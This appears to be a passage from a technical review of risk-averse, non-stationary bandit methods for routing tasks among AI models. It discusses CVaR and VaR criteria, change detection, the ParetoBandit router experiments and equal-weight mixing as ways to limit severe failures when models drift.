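Bandit researchers have long studied options whose payoffs change over time, but mostly to maximise the average payoff. Benac and Godin believed their 2021 paper was the first to combine such changes with risk aversion. They simulated eight options whose losses followed bell curves. Each option's average loss stayed fixed, but its spread drifted and could easily grow or shrink sevenfold over 2,000 rounds. The aim was to pick the option whose worst 10% of losses had the lowest average.

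Over 1,000 runs, two rules that gave more weight to recent losses did clearly better than one that weighted all past losses equally. A very short memory worked best. Each new loss from an option halved the weight of that option's earlier losses, so the latest four carried about 94% of the weight.

Such a short memory can work when losses follow a bell curve, because even an ordinary loss gives some information about the spread. It wouldn't work for rare failures. Model A, which fails in 1% of tasks, has a 96% chance of completing any four tasks without a failure, so a rule with this memory would nearly always rate it as perfect.

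Benac and Godin also explain that no guarantee can cover every possible kind of drift. Later work gets guarantees by assuming limits on how the options change. *A Risk-Averse Framework for Non-Stationary Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Alami, Mahfoud and Achab, 2023) assumes that each option stays the same between sudden changes.

1. *Choose the option with the best risk score*, with a bonus for options that have short records.
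2. *Watch each option's results for a sudden change.* When a statistical test detects one, the rule discards that option's record and starts again.
3. *Use a small share of tasks to try options at random.* Without these trials, a change in a neglected option would go unnoticed.

The bound on regret is lowest when the share of random trials is √(AK/T), where A is the number of options, K the number of changes and T the number of tasks. In the simulation, with five options and six changes in 40,000 tasks, that share is 2.7%. If changes keep arriving at the same pace, K grows in proportion to T and the share never falls, so the operator has to keep running random trials indefinitely.

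The rule had lower regret than alternatives that used only recent results or gradually discounted old ones, both in simulation and on click data from Yahoo's front page. But each trial had only two possible results, so CVaR ranks options only by how often the bad result occurs. These experiments therefore test how well the rule detects changes but provide little evidence about severe failures.

*Risk-Averse Learning with Non-Stationary Distributions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) allows gradual change but limits the total, V, which is the sum of the Wasserstein distances between each round's distribution and the next. The paper also proves that CVaR over the worst fraction a can change by at most 1/a times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions of outcomes. Model A's CVaR changes by this maximum when its failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%. A hundredth of its results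 move by 100 points, which is a distance of 1, and its CVaR at 5% falls by 1/0.05 times that distance, or 20 points.

The learning rule restarts at regular intervals, and with enough samples its average regret is of order (V/T)^(1/5), where V/T is the drift per round. Halving this bound therefore requires reducing that drift to 1/32 of its size. In a simulation of parking prices, the rule's price kept up with the best price as demand shifted.

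An operator could in principle use this rule to adjust the split between models when losses are measured over a batch of tasks, because the batch loss is a weighted sum of the models' losses and so satisfies the paper's convexity condition. The rule doesn't cover a random mixture scored on single tasks, because CVaR is then concave in the weights. Even for batches, the rule needs several observations before each adjustment. The parking simulation used eight, which for an operator could mean eight batches.

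### The missing case of a moving mixture

No published study appears to examine how to track the best mixture when the arms change and the criterion favours mixing. This may be partly because mixture weights are continuous. *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (2025) notes that researchers have studied drift much less for continuous choices than for choices among separate arms.

Recent work on bandits with changing options still aims to find the single best option. In *Beyond Expected Values*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) analyse CVaR bandits within a method for planning several moves ahead, where the estimated value of a move changes as the search explores what could follow it. They assume that each option eventually stabilises and that one option is best. They average the options' separate CVaRs instead of calculating the CVaR of the mixture, and note that the two generally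 differ.

Tatlı and colleagues designed rules for learning mixtures, but they assume that the models never change. Their rules count every past result equally, so after 10,000 tasks on an old version of a model, the next 1,000 on a new version would make up only an eleventh of the model's record.

Their explore-then-commit rule has two further problems. It stops adjusting the weights after the exploration phase, and in the conference paper it then gives each model its remaining tasks in one block. The order makes no difference if the models stay the same, but if they change, one model might handle all its remaining tasks before the change and another might handle all of its remaining tasks after it.

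The version that starts with a coarse grid and zooms in can also get stuck. In Tatlı and colleagues' design, it keeps only a small range around the best weights at each stage and permanently discards the rest. In the Gini example, where the best share is 80%, a grid with steps of 10% would narrow the range to between 70% and 90%, and then to between 78% and 82%. If the weaker model's success rate then rises to 45%, the best share becomes 89%, which is outside the remaining range. Staying at 82% loses only about 0.001 on this criterion, but the loss could be large for a criterion that peaks sharply.

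### A router tested on changing models

The closest practical evidence comes from Taberner-Miller's ParetoBandit, a router for language models. It learns from a quality score for each answer, keeps average spending under a ceiling and counts older results progressively less. A result from 333 requests ago counts 37% as much as a new one, and one from 1,000 requests ago counts 5% as much.

Taberner-Miller tested the router on 1,824 benchmark questions with three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Large and Gemini-2.5-Pro. The most expensive costs about 530 times as much as the cheapest. Another language model had scored all the answers beforehand, so Taberner-Miller could change a model's quality or price partway through and see how it responded.

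In one of Taberner-Miller's experiments, Mistral-Large's quality dropped by about 18% after a third of the questions and recovered after two thirds. Under the middle of three spending ceilings, the model's share of requests fell from 71% to 50% when its quality dropped, and rose only to 54% after its quality recovered. The slow return did little harm, since average quality in the last third was still 97.5% of its level in the first.

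The response to the drop was also incomplete, as half of the requests still went to Mistral-Large. Its average score while degraded was 0.75, below the 0.793 that Llama achieved at about an eighteenth of the cost.

The router handled the other changes well. When Gemini became almost free, average quality rose by as much as 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1, and spending returned to about the ceiling once the old price came back. A version that discounted old results but didn't control spending overshot the ceiling by up to 5.5 times. When Taberner-Miller added a good, cheap fourth model, the router gave it 20 compulsory trials and adopted it within about 142 requests. The router rejected a bad fourth model in every run.

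All of this concerns average quality, and the same settings would work badly for rare failures. A result loses half its weight after about 230 requests. If a model fails severely once in 1,000 requests, one failure will usually carry little weight by the time the next occurs.

An operator might try to limit failures with the spending control, by counting failures in place of spending. The control raises a penalty when the recent average is above the limit and lowers it otherwise. But every request costs money, whereas almost none ends in a severe failure. With a 1% limit and Taberner-Miller's settings, a single failure would push the penalty up for about 30 requests, and the effect would take about 100 to wear off. The router would therefore give more weight to avoiding failures just after one occurred than it would later, even if the risk hadn't changed. Slower settings would reduce these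 swings but also delay the response to a real change in risk.

### Noticing that a model has become more dangerous

Suppose a model normally fails on 1% of tasks, and an operator checks it after every 1,000 tasks, raising an alarm if it failed on at least 16 of them. If the failure rate hasn't changed, a check has about a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If the rate has doubled to 2%, the first check has about an 84% chance of catching the change. For a model that normally fails once in 10,000 tasks, the same check requires 100,000 tasks.

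The delay matters most when the operator has to keep severe failures within a limit. In the earlier example, where the stronger model's failure rate doubled to 4%, keeping the old weights produces about nine more severe failures per 1,000 tasks than the limit allows.

A moving window of recent results suits gradual drift, because the operator never has to decide whether a change has happened. A short window contains too few failures, but a long one includes outdated results. Change detection suits sudden updates. The record can keep growing until the operator detects a change, but if the operator misses one, the outdated results stay in. When a developer announces an update, the operator does not need either method and can treat the new version as a new model, testing it before giving it many tasks.

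### Equal weights

An operator could also divide tasks equally instead of looking for the best weights, an approach that has worked surprisingly well in finance. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 methods of choosing a portfolio with putting the same amount into each asset. None was consistently better than equal shares across seven datasets. They estimated that for 25 assets, the standard method of optimising a portfolio would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal shares, because errors in the estimates outweighed the benefits.

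The comparison suits an operator who splits batches of tasks to protect the total. Equal shares need no estimates, and in the example above they remained best even after one model's chance of a flaw doubled. They are also a sensible choice when one of two models may have a flaw and the operator can't tell which one, or how bad the flaw would be.

Equal weights can be a poor choice in other cases. They produce a failure rate of 1.05%, which exceeds the 1% limit even before the models or tasks change. With lower-tail CVaR on single tasks, an equal mixture of A and B is worse than either model. The investors in the study held all the assets at once, whereas each task goes to a single model.

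### Criteria that don't jump

An operator can make sudden changes less likely to cause trouble by choosing a suitable criterion. VaR is a bad choice because it can jump when a model's failure rate barely changes. If a model scores −100 whenever it fails, its VaR at 5% is 0 when it fails in 4.9% of tasks and −100 when it fails in 5.1%, while its CVaR moves only from −98 to −100. Alami and colleagues exclude criteria that can jump like this, because a change too small to detect could then drastically change the score.

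Optimising makes the problem worse. Suppose an operator wants as much value as possible while keeping VaR at 0, and the most valuable model fails in 8% of tasks while the alternative never fails. The operator can send 62% of tasks to the first model, for an overall failure rate of 4.96%. If that model's failure rate then rises to 8.1%, the overall rate passes 5% and VaR drops to −100. VaR is unaffected by failures up to the 5% threshold, so the plan that maximises value has a failure rate just below it.

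Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2022), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, study the general question of whether a decision that is best under an assumed distribution still scores about as well when the true distribution is slightly different. They show that, for a broad class of problems, decisions that optimise VaR fail this test, while those that optimise convex risk measures such as CVaR generally pass it.

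The best choice can change even when the test is passed. Under CVaR, it switches from A to B when A's failure rate crosses 1.5%. But the two models score almost the same near that point, so an operator who picks the wrong one loses little.

### Keeping up with models that aren't in use

Mixing keeps producing results from every model, an advantage that none of the criteria measure. An operator who commits to one model learns nothing more about the others. The usual bandit rules reduce this problem but don't solve it when models change. If a rule gives an inferior model 100 × log T of the first T tasks, the model gets about one task in every 100 after 10,000 tasks, but only about one in every 10,000 after a million. So the longer the rule has run, the longer the operator takes to notice that the model has improved.

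Permanently giving the other model a small share of tasks fixes this. Suppose an operator who uses model A gives 2.7% of tasks to B, the share in the simulation by Alami and colleagues. The CVaR of the pooled results falls from −20 to about −21.1. If B improved so much that it never failed, switching to it would gain 20 points. As a rough guide, the trials are worthwhile if there is more than about a 5% chance that B will improve this much and that the operator would otherwise miss it.

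The operator learns more from these trials when failures are common. Out of 10,000 tasks, B would get 270. B used to fail in 10% of tasks, so 270 successes in a row would clearly show that it had improved. If the operator instead used B for most tasks and gave 270 to A, it would expect 2.7 failures at A's usual rate of 1% and 5.4 if that rate had doubled. That difference is too small to show reliably whether the rate had changed. If failures happen once in 10,000 tasks, the operator would learn almost nothing from the trials.

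The need for information therefore supports a small share for trials, not the much larger shares that a criterion such as the Gini deviation would give. Trials don't always require live tasks. An operator can send a copy of a request to a second model and discard the answer after scoring it, so that no user depends on the result. This takes extra computing, and it doesn't work for an agent whose actions take effect before anyone can discard them.
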